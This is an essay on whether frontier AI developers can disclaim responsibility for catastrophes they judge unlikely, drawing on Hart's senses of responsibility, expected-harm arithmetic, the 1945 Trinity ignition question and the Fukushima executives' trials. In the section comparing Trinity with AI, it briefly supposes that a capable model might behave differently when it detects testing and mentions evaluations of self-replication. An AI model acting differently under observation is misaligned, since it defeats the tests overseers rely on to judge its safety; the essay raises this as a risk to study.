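# Responsibility for AI catastrophes that developers consider unlikely

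## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They continue to build these models even though some of their leaders and employees say publicly that AI could cause catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A few have estimated the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. Elon Musk has given a figure as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Also in September, ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) covered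 new warnings from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer can accept that a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, and decide to build the system anyway. It can also deny that it would be responsible if the catastrophe happened, either explicitly or by offering a reason that would free it from blame if the reason were sound.

"Unlikely" covers an enormous range of probabilities. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A crash is unlikely, but any sane passenger would refuse. If the chance were one in 10³⁰, Häggström would not object, since crossing a street is more dangerous than that. So a developer who says only that a catastrophe is unlikely has said little about whether the risk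 is acceptable.

### Five grounds for disclaiming responsibility

At least five different reasons can support the last step, and each meets its hardest test in a different case.

1. The harm was improbable, and nobody can answer for every remote possibility. The tests are the 1945 Trinity explosion, before which physicists considered whether a nuclear blast might ignite the atmosphere, and the trials of the Fukushima executives who thought a large tsunami unlikely.
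2. Nobody intended the harm. Illinois SB 3444 and a strict liability bill, which set opposite rules for the same catastrophe, test how much that should count in law.
3. Someone else would have built the system, so holding back would have changed nothing. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 tests this one.
4. The developer warned people. Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, with its warning of existential risk, is the test.
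5. A user did it, or the AI itself did. The test is a run of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

A developer can use several of these at once, but they can conflict. For instance, a warning is evidence that the developer foresaw the harm, which makes it harder for the developer to claim afterwards to have been surprised.

### What "responsible" means

Much of the disagreement over these grounds comes from the different meanings of "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in the 1960s with a story about a sea captain, in which the word changes meaning several times. Karin Boxer examines the story in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but he spent the voyage drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship and everyone else on it. He always maintained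 that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors judged him sane and therefore responsible for his actions. A criminal court found him criminally responsible for his negligence, a civil court held him legally responsible for the losses, and he is also morally responsible for the deaths.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as captain, engineer, director or safety lead, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Hart used the term broadly enough to cover two friends on a climbing trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Boxer goes further, arguing that being a moral agent is itself a role, with a lifelong duty to see that one's actions meet the requirements of morality. If she is right, a developer is not excused by the fact that nobody gave it the job of protecting the public. Peter Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016),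 traces the responsibilities of public office to authority and power more than to the mental or physical capacities of the officeholder. He is writing about public institutions, but the idea applies fairly easily to an executive who decides whether to release a model.

Anything that brings about an outcome, such as a storm or a faulty gasket, is causally responsible for it. Causal responsibility implies no blame and does not rule out other kinds of responsibility. The captain may have been right that the storms were causally responsible, but getting the ship through bad weather was still his job. Likewise, "the AI did it" can be true as a statement about cause and still leave people responsible in other ways.

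Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an act or outcome. Legal responsibility means being open to punishment, or to a duty to pay, under the law. The two often coincide, but not always. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* describes a customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop. Most people think he owes the owner something, but few would call him blameworthy. A person can also behave very badly without breaking any law.

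Hart's remaining sense is capacity, which the doctors found that the captain had. John Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, describes it as the ability to answer for oneself by giving justifications and excuses, even bad ones. A developer who wants to shift the blame onto an AI system therefore has to argue that the system can answer for what it did, which is a much larger claim than that it was a cause.

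Gardner's account also affects how to interpret some of the five grounds. On his view, anyone who justifies or excuses an act accepts that they must answer for it. A developer who says "someone worse would have built it", or that the risk was small enough to be worth taking, is offering a justification. The justification may be good, but a developer who gives it has conceded being the right party to ask. Accountability goes beyond answering privately, because it requires developers to explain their conduct to others and bear consequences they can enforce.

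### Imposing a risk and causing a harm

Two people leave the same party equally drunk and drive home. One hits and kills a pedestrian, while the other finds the road empty and gets home without an accident.

The second driver caused no death, and no victim can sue her. But she imposed a risk, meaning she exposed other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurred. Conversely, a sober, careful driver may kill a child who runs out from between two parked cars. He caused a death but imposed no more risk than anyone does by driving.

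Philosophers discuss such pairs as cases of moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out the puzzle. It seems plausible that people deserve moral judgment only for what they control. The drunk drivers controlled the same things, yet most of us condemn the one who killed somebody more harshly. Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. He argues that the driver who killed somebody is responsible for more things but is no more to blame. Others, including Michael Moore, think that results do add to blame. This dispute matters less for developers than one might expect, because the driver who got home safely acted wrongly on either view.

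The same article describes experiments by Kneer and Machery that suggest how far outcomes can distort judgment. People who compared two stories that differed only in their outcome tended to blame both agents equally. People who read only one story blamed the agent more if the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. A court that sits after a catastrophe hears only one story. Before the catastrophe, the distortion presumably favors the developer, whose conduct looks careful because nothing has happened yet.

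John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone is wrong unless the person imposing it can justify doing so, even if no harm results. According to a review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he considers only the act of imposing the risk and sets aside any distress the victims may feel. Almost everything people do, including driving sober, puts someone at some risk, so a flat prohibition would make ordinary life impossible. Oberdiek's claim therefore has to be a demand for justification.

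The distinction matters in practice for the largest harms. American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, treats negligence that hurts someone differently from negligence that doesn't, so a negligent driver who harms no one owes no damages. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, distinguish prospective responsibility, which concerns who has to prevent a bad outcome, from retrospective responsibility, which concerns who answers for it afterwards. Only prospective responsibility is of practical use in the case of extinction, so anyone who wants to hold a developer to account has to do it while the harm is still only a risk.

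### Fault and expected harm

Lawyers grade fault partly by what a person knew and partly by how much care they took. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Recklessness is knowingly disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, whether or not one was at fault.

None of these definitions mentions intention. A developer can answer a charge of murder by saying that it never meant any harm, but not a charge of negligence or recklessness. A developer whose leaders have publicly put the risk at 10% will find it hard to say that they did not know about it. It could still dispute whether the risk was substantial, whether its leaders disregarded it, and whether the benefits justified it.

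To judge whether a risk was worth taking, people often start from expected harm, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. Suppose a chemical warehouse has a 1% chance this year of a large fire that would kill 100 people, and a 10% chance of a small one that would kill two. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.2 deaths. The large fire is one-tenth as likely as the small one but accounts for five-sixths of the total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the 1975 Reactor Safety Study brought the use of "risk" to mean expected harm into risk analysis, and this is now the standard technical meaning in many fields.

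By the same arithmetic, calling a catastrophe improbable does not settle much when the harm is vast. Häggström multiplies a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths. He does not treat this figure as conclusive, because philosophers still dispute how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses, a problem the Trinity physicists faced in practice. He also points out that risks add up. If a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's models. If the risks are independent, the chance of survival falls below one half after 35 releases.

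Expected harm is a limited guide. Calculating it requires a probability, and a developer's figure is a degree of belief, because we have no record of other civilizations developing advanced AI from which to calculate a frequency. Expected harm also ignores who bears the risk. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* makes this criticism of utilitarianism, which draws no moral distinction between taking a serious risk for one's own gain and making someone else take it. Unlike AI developers, the taxi driver asked his passengers. Häggström thinks that a developer needs democratic consent and that no company has it. He does not require the consent of every person on Earth, since that would give everyone a veto over any large project.

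### A test of coherence

In all the cases that follow, a disclaimer fails if the reason given for it conflicts with what the same developer says or does elsewhere. This is a working rule that has no legal standing and is not Hart's.

A company might see a one-in-ten chance that its models will cure most cancers, and expect credit if they do. It might also see a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe, but say that an outcome so improbable could not be its responsibility. It has to give up one of these claims, because the same probability can't rule out blame while allowing credit. Cane notes a similar habit in politics, where ministers take credit for what officials did in their name. A minister who does that can hardly disown the same officials' failures by saying that somebody else did the work.

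To test whether a developer contradicts itself, its denial of blame has to be compared with claims that involve the same ground. A company that takes credit for cures it was aiming at and denies blame for deaths it was not aiming at is consistent, because it bases both claims on intention and intended only the cures. It would contradict itself if it also took credit for lucky discoveries that nobody there had planned. If a developer denies blame because it gave warnings, the relevant comparison is with what it told customers about safety. If it argues that someone else would have built the same thing, the comparison is with what it tells investors and recruits about how much its own work matters.

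A developer that fails the test is not necessarily guilty, because it loses only one ground for its disclaimer and may have a better one. The disclaimer may also be wrong even if the developer passes. A drunk driver could pass easily if he takes no credit for the nights he got home safely, never claims to drive well, and regards any pedestrian he might hit as unlucky. His views are consistent, but he still should not be driving. A developer could be just as consistent about a 1% chance of killing everyone. To show that the developer was wrong, a critic would have to argue that it had no right to impose that risk on other people, which does not depend on whether its views are consistent.

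## The 1945 Trinity test and the estimated chance of igniting the atmosphere

On July 16, 1945, scientists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb, set off the first one in the New Mexico desert in a test code-named Trinity. Three years earlier, some of them had asked whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not. But they reached that conclusion in secret, on behalf of people who had never heard of the project, and one of its leaders reportedly said later that he would have accepted a risk of up to about three in a million. Trinity is therefore a good case for examining the claim that nobody has to answer for a harm that improbable.

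### What the physicists calculated

In the summer of 1942, perhaps eight physicists met in Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory. They wanted to know whether the heat of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, could make light nuclei fuse and so power a much larger weapon. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction might spread around the planet. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

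*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes an interview with Hans Bethe, who belonged to the group and later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that while Oppenheimer went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned. At Los Alamos, Teller then had Emil Konopinski study the question much more thoroughly.

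Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin reported the result in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. They deliberately overestimated energy production by assuming that every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction, and that each reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic of the likely ones. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, and most of that energy escapes because air is transparent.

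Energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest above 100 billion degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. No bomb could come close to those conditions, because it would have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 meters in radius to that temperature. The ball had to be that large because the particles from each fusion travel about 50 meters before giving up their energy. Bethe (1946) estimated that the bombs of the time heated the surrounding air or water to around one million degrees. The center of an ordinary star is about 20 times hotter, and even there hydrogen takes billions of years to burn, in a reaction the star can sustain only because its radiation takes so long to escape.

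The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and even less likely that it would spread without limit. They allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had analyzed. They also wrote that the complexity of the argument and its thin experimental basis made further work "highly desirable". That sentence is now famous, but the report dates from 1946, the year after the test. Bethe insisted that the answer had been clear before Trinity, and his own worry on the morning of the test was that a part he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets at the test site on the end of the world.

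### Where three in a million comes from

The number comes from a single 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would not have gone ahead if calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth above approximately three in one million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", she added, and the project continued.

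The estimate is almost certainly wrong. The physicist Adrian Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the Los Alamos report and no result from which anyone could derive one. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had already answered a 1975 article that repeated the number, writing that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities.

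The limit is somewhat better attested. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe believed that Buck had misunderstood Compton completely. Kent replies that Compton never corrected an article that showed him gambling with humanity's future, and infers that he probably did say it. Compton had about three years to object before he died in 1962. Even so, his other recorded remark on the subject, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending mankind, is hard to reconcile with accepting a chance of just under three in a million. Later retellings have also garbled the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

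Compton probably did name this limit, but he did so 14 years after the test, and neither Buck's article nor Bethe's recollections show that anyone applied it in 1945. The limit is still useful for the moral argument because people with the power to take such a risk rarely say how large a risk they would accept.

### Seven thousand expected deaths

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at Compton's limit of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

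An obvious objection is that 7,000 deaths was never a possible outcome, because either nobody would die or everybody would. Kent addressed the same objection when he wrote about the RHIC, a particle collider in New York State that some people feared might produce a form of matter that would consume the planet. One group of physicists had calculated that the risk was below two in 100 million and called this safe. With six billion people alive, a risk of that size could still mean up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks the government clearly would not have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He then argues that people usually prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance. By that reasoning, the gamble is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths, and anyone who rejects the deaths should reject the gamble. The leader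 of the CERN panel on collider safety called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent's appeal to risk aversion is the weakest step in his argument. Many people would choose a three-in-a-million chance of extinction over 7,000 certain deaths, because then almost certainly nobody would die. But they would have to ignore everything that extinction destroys besides the people alive at the time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between them is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Kent estimates that roughly 10¹⁷ people could still live on Earth if humanity lasts as long as the planet remains habitable. By that estimate, Compton's limit of three in a million allows an expected loss of 300 billion lives. Häggström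 has come to regard future generations as an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI, because the people already alive are reason enough to worry.

Even without counting future generations, 7,000 expected deaths is far too many to call the risk negligible, though the test could still have been justified. The Second World War killed more than 20,000 people a day on average, so if the bomb could be expected to end the war even one day sooner, testing it could reduce expected deaths overall. Courts make a similar comparison when they apply the cost-benefit test for negligence. By July 1945, however, the original reason for the project was much weaker. Germany had surrendered, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the project months before, once it was clear that there would be no German bomb.

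Kent also compares catastrophic risks with limits governments already enforce. British radiation guidelines for nuclear waste cap the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people at one in a million per year. Scaled up to all of humanity, that standard allows a risk of about one in 10¹⁵ per year. Compton's limit is three billion times higher, although he set it for a single wartime test.

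### Can very small chances be ignored?

Parfit thought that people can usually ignore a very small chance, except when the act could affect a very large number of people or when the chance comes up a very large number of times. In his example, a nuclear reactor has a thousand components, each with a one-in-a-million chance on any given day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. An engineer who considers one component at a time could dismiss every one of these chances. But if there are 100 such reactors, their operators run the risk 100,000 times a day, and the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten days is about 63%.

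Trinity was a single test, so it falls under the first exception only. A series of ever more capable AI models falls under both.

The opposing view goes back at least to the naturalist Buffon. In the 18th century he calculated from mortality tables that a healthy man of 56 had about a one in 10,000 chance of dying within a day. Men of that age don't go through the day fearing death, so Buffon proposed treating any chance that small as zero. Compton's limit is about 33 times smaller, so under Buffon's rule the test could have gone ahead without further thought. Bradley Monton defends a similar rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that a person has only one life and can reasonably neglect chances that will almost certainly never come up in it. Monton lets people set their own thresholds, and his is about one in two quadrillion. Compton's limit is billions of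 times larger, so Monton's threshold gives no reason to ignore it.

Buffon and Monton are responding to a real problem. If people choose only by expected value, a tiny chance of a vast enough harm or benefit can outweigh everything else. Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a mugger who has no weapon and instead promises his victim an astronomically large reward in exchange for his wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can raise the promise until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Counting future generations leads to the same problem. Häggström points out that on some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people might ever live, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths. The chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe is probably greater than that, and a theory that forbids people to cross the street is mistaken.

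In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson argue against using a threshold for negligible risks. Suppose a factory's fumes are certain to kill one person in a city of a million, and each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of being the victim. Under Buffon's threshold, the owner may ignore the risk to each resident, and so ignore a certain death. The owner could also divide the risk by hour or by type of leak until every part is small enough to ignore.

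Adding up all the pieces before applying the threshold would fix this, but the owner would then have to know the total risk, including every remote contribution, before ignoring any part of it. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle either tells people to ignore risks they should not ignore or is unusable by anyone with limited time and information. A developer can make the same mistake in good faith by judging each model, release and way of failing separately and finding no reason to stop in any of them.

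In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider whether their concern about tiny risks would prohibit even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way in which a falling pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. Trinity was different because Teller had described a specific mechanism that depended on setting off the bomb. This reasoning helps with everyday acts such as dropping a pencil or crossing a street, but probably not with Pascal's mugger, who demands money by threatening an unlikely catastrophe and can invent a mechanism for it.

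Developers do not need a full solution to that puzzle, because the probabilities they discuss are much larger. Even one in a million is far above any threshold like Monton's. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution carries the heavier burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so harmful, and he places the burden on whoever wants to set a catastrophic risk aside. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound for a risk to the whole species. Compton's limit is 30 times higher than that rate.

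### When the calculation itself may be wrong

So far we have treated three in a million as the actual probability, but people who calculate a risk can make mistakes. For very small risks, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated result.

Ord and colleagues express this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

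where P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. That is the only one of these terms a safety report can supply, since no argument can fully account for its own failure.

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so its readers estimate only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. Even if it does, they think a catastrophe would be unlikely, with a chance of one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.000000001 × 0.999 to the risk, or just under one in a billion. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so checking the original calculation to another decimal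 place would not reduce it.

Uncertainty about a risk estimated at one in a billion is mostly a reason to raise the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. If the estimate were 40%, the true risk could equally be lower. Ord and colleagues show that even a reader who doubts the method, and is 90% sure that the report's figure should be taken at face value, would have to raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

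The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The people who run a project may be even less accurate about its risks. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster put the risk at about one in 100.

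The hardest number to estimate is the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that almost nobody has any idea what this number should be for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's accelerator near Geneva. If it were as low as one in a billion, the correction in the worked example would be negligible. Developers therefore can't apply the formula mechanically. They have to ask what would happen if their main safety argument were wrong, and whether a second argument would still hold.

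Toby Ord (2022) credits the Trinity scientists with checking whether the test could ignite the atmosphere, but criticizes how they did it. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that the project could have asked one team to build the strongest case against going ahead and another to redo the analysis independently. He compares Trinity with Castle Bravo, a 1954 test of a thermonuclear bomb. The Los Alamos scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it supplied most of the energy, and the bomb exploded with about three times the predicted force. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Because such experts could make so large a mistake after years of further work, Ord doubts that the chance of a major error in 1945 was below 1%.

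Castle Bravo shows that these scientists could make serious mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence that a mistake could have led to ignition. An error by a factor of three would not have come close to igniting the air, because the air around a bomb was many thousands of times too cool. Bethe also made an argument that relied less on the scientists' calculations. He noted that the elements common in air and water are also common in stars, and would burn quickly there if they could burn at any temperature up to 20 million degrees. He counted this only as supporting evidence, since estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depend on theory.

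With a 1% chance of a flaw in the calculation and a 0.03% chance that the air would ignite if there was one, the formula gives three in a million. So Compton's figure was indefensible as the result of a calculation, but it would not have been a foolish guess if Compton had not seen the calculations, as Bethe recalled. Bethe's "simply impossible" assumes that the physics is right. According to Time, he was more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

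### Consent and fairness

The figure of 7,000 expected deaths doesn't show who chose to take the risk and who had to bear it. In 1945, more than nine in ten people lived outside the United States. A farmer in Argentina had no say in the test and little to gain from it, and its success was a disaster for a family in Hiroshima.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic can meet that condition because the people drivers endanger usually benefit from roads too, but the Trinity test is much harder to fit into any such system.

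Oberdiek also believes in a right against risk and bases it on autonomy, because imposing a risk on someone takes away a safe option they would otherwise have had. Whether the scientists imposed a risk in 1945 has to depend on what they had reason to believe at the time. A critic could reply that nobody lost a safe option, because the air could not burn, but by that reasoning a drunk driver imposes no risk if the road happens to be empty.

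Contractualists ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, and many of them refuse to add up small complaints from different people. They disagree about when to assess those complaints. The ex ante view is that they depend on each person's prospects before the act. At Compton's limit, everyone alive had a three-in-a-million chance of dying, roughly the risk a modern driver accepts on a trip of several hundred miles, and 2.3 billion complaints of that size count for no more than one. A soldier waiting to invade Japan had far more at stake. On the ex ante view, the test could therefore be justified even though the expected number of deaths was 7,000.

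On the ex post view, a person's complaint depends on how they actually end up, so anyone who dies has a complaint as serious as death, however small the chance was beforehand. Taken literally, this would rule out driving and most medicine, since they eventually kill somebody. Some contractualists therefore discount the complaint by the probability that anyone will end up with it. This discount gives a strange result when either everyone dies or no one does. A pollutant that gave each of 2.3 billion people an independent three-in-a-million chance of death would almost certainly kill thousands, so their complaints would keep their full weight. The Trinity test carried the same risk for each person and the same expected death toll, but it would almost certainly kill no one, so the complaints against it are discounted to nearly nothing. The discount thus treats the danger to all of humanity as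 the lesser problem, which seems to overlook the worst thing about it, that everyone could die together.

Consent would address some of these worries, but giving everyone a veto would block any large project. Hansson, whom Häggström cites, argues that anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because people cannot opt out. Ord makes a more modest objection to Trinity, that arguably no single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, should have decided for the rest of humanity whether the checking had been thorough enough. The test was too secret to put to a vote in 1945, but a few physicists with no stake in the bomb could have reviewed it.

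### Häggström's comparison with AI

Häggström sees Trinity as the one striking precedent for what AI developers are doing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the company wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and that further research was needed to understand such risks. Häggström finds this eerily close to the last sentence of the Los Alamos report. In both cases, the people in charge thought a catastrophe was unlikely, admitted the evidence was incomplete, and went ahead.

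The famous sentence from Los Alamos resembles OpenAI's caveat, but it was written the year after the test, whereas OpenAI published its caveat with the release. The Los Alamos sentence is therefore not good evidence that anyone read such a warning before the test and went ahead anyway.

A larger difference is that the Trinity physicists understood their risk better than AI developers understand theirs. Teller worried about a specific reaction, and physicists could calculate its limits with theories that experiments had already confirmed at similar energies. They could exaggerate the danger at every step and still show that the air would not burn. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable model will do. They rely heavily on tests, and Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after release. A sufficiently capable model might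 also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. AI developers therefore have no trustworthy estimate of the risk, even if they assume their safety argument is sound.

The comparison is also too favorable to AI developers in one respect. Bethe and his colleagues went ahead because they were convinced that the catastrophe could not happen, whereas several leaders of AI companies have said that AI could cause one. Häggström cites an estimate of 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance that AI causes extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. That is a serious argument, but a developer who uses it to justify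 taking the risk can no longer say that the risk was too small to matter.

Trinity showed that a bomb of its size would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1946 Bethe was confident that any conceivable improved bomb would also be safe, but he still called a detailed new analysis "absolutely essential" before anyone tested one. The equivalent for AI would be a new safety case for each more capable model, since the lack of great harm from the last model is little evidence that the next one will be safe.

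## The Fukushima trials: executives who thought a large tsunami unlikely

Like the Trinity physicists, the executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) thought a catastrophe unlikely. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The main question in two long-running cases has been whether the executives should have foreseen the tsunami. The courts acquitted them in the criminal case. In a shareholder suit, one court ordered four of them to pay about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court cancelled the order. TEPCO itself had to compensate the victims whether or not anyone was at fault.

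### What the executives knew

In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of the ocean trench off northeastern Japan. Its seismologists counted three great tsunami earthquakes along the trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Nobody had recorded one off Fukushima, but the trench had the same basic structure along its whole length, so they concluded that one could happen anywhere on it. Assuming that such earthquakes strike at random and at a constant average rate, they put the chance of at least one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch of about 200 kilometers, such as the one off Fukushima.

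The Tokyo High Court listed the forecast's weaknesses at length in its 2025 judgment in the shareholders' suit, available from the Courts of Japan. Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office would have preferred that the forecast not be published, and they got a sentence about the lack of data added to its preface. In 2003 the headquarters graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had meanwhile published the method that utilities used to calculate tsunami heights, which assumed no such earthquake along the trench off Fukushima. In 2004 the society asked six seismologists to divide their confidence between the two views. On average they gave 0.6 to the forecast's view and 0.4 to the other.

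In 2008, TEPCO used the forecast to estimate how high a tsunami could be at the Fukushima plant. The nuclear regulator had told utilities to recheck their plants against new safety guidelines, and TEPCO's civil engineers expected the reviewers to insist on using the forecast. A TEPCO subsidiary modeled an earthquake like that of 1896 off Fukushima and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 meters. The main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 meters above the reference level. The buildings' doors and air intakes were not watertight, and their emergency power equipment was on the ground floors and in the basements.

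On June 10, 2008, the engineers spent more than an hour and a half briefing Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. The estimated wave height of 15.7 meters astonished everyone in the room. To keep out such a wave with a wall alone, the company would have to build one about 10 meters high on top of the 10-meter-high ground. The engineers told Muto that the forecast lacked clear evidence but that science could not rule it out, and that TEPCO would have to use it to pass the review. Their handout also included a chart, made with an unfinished method, that put the annual chance of a wave reaching the slightly higher ground at reactor 6 at between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

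In July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast before TEPCO built anything. His staff wrote in a memo soon afterwards that they expected the study to take about three years, and that TEPCO should take whatever measures it could in the meantime because it could not completely refute the forecast. By March 2011 the plant still had no protection against a wave higher than 10 meters.

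Muto's superior, Ichiro Takekuro, heard about the plan in August 2008. At a meeting of top executives in February 2009, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 meters was possible, and nobody asked why they thought so. TEPCO reported the 15.7-meter estimate to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The earthquake that caused the tsunami had a magnitude of 9.0 and was much larger than the one in the forecast. Water covered the 10-meter-high ground and cut the power to the reactors' cooling systems. Hydrogen explosions injured 13 people, and the prosecution attributed 44 deaths to the evacuation. Most of the dead were sick or elderly, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*.

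### The criminal case

Public prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. A citizens' panel overruled them by voting twice for prosecution, according to *News Watch*, published by CNIC, an organization critical of nuclear power. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, for professional negligence resulting in death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the Tokyo High Court dismissed the appeal in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024. The Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final on March 5, 2025.

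The Supreme Court of Japan's final decision, *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), decides the case on foreseeability, meaning whether the defendants could have recognized a "realistic possibility" that a wave would rise above the 10-meter ground. The judges accepted the lower courts' view that the forecast did not show such a possibility. It lacked positive evidence, the headquarters had little confidence in it, and neither the nuclear regulator nor local governments had fully adopted it.

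The available precautions mattered as much as the tsunami forecast. The prosecution argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant until it had a seawall, not that it could have finished one in time. That made the case harder to win, because TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity. The High Court reasoned that a duty to take such a drastic step requires a correspondingly high degree of foreseeability, and the Supreme Court agreed. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the criminal law scholar 前田 (2025) considers this the outcome to expect under established doctrine.

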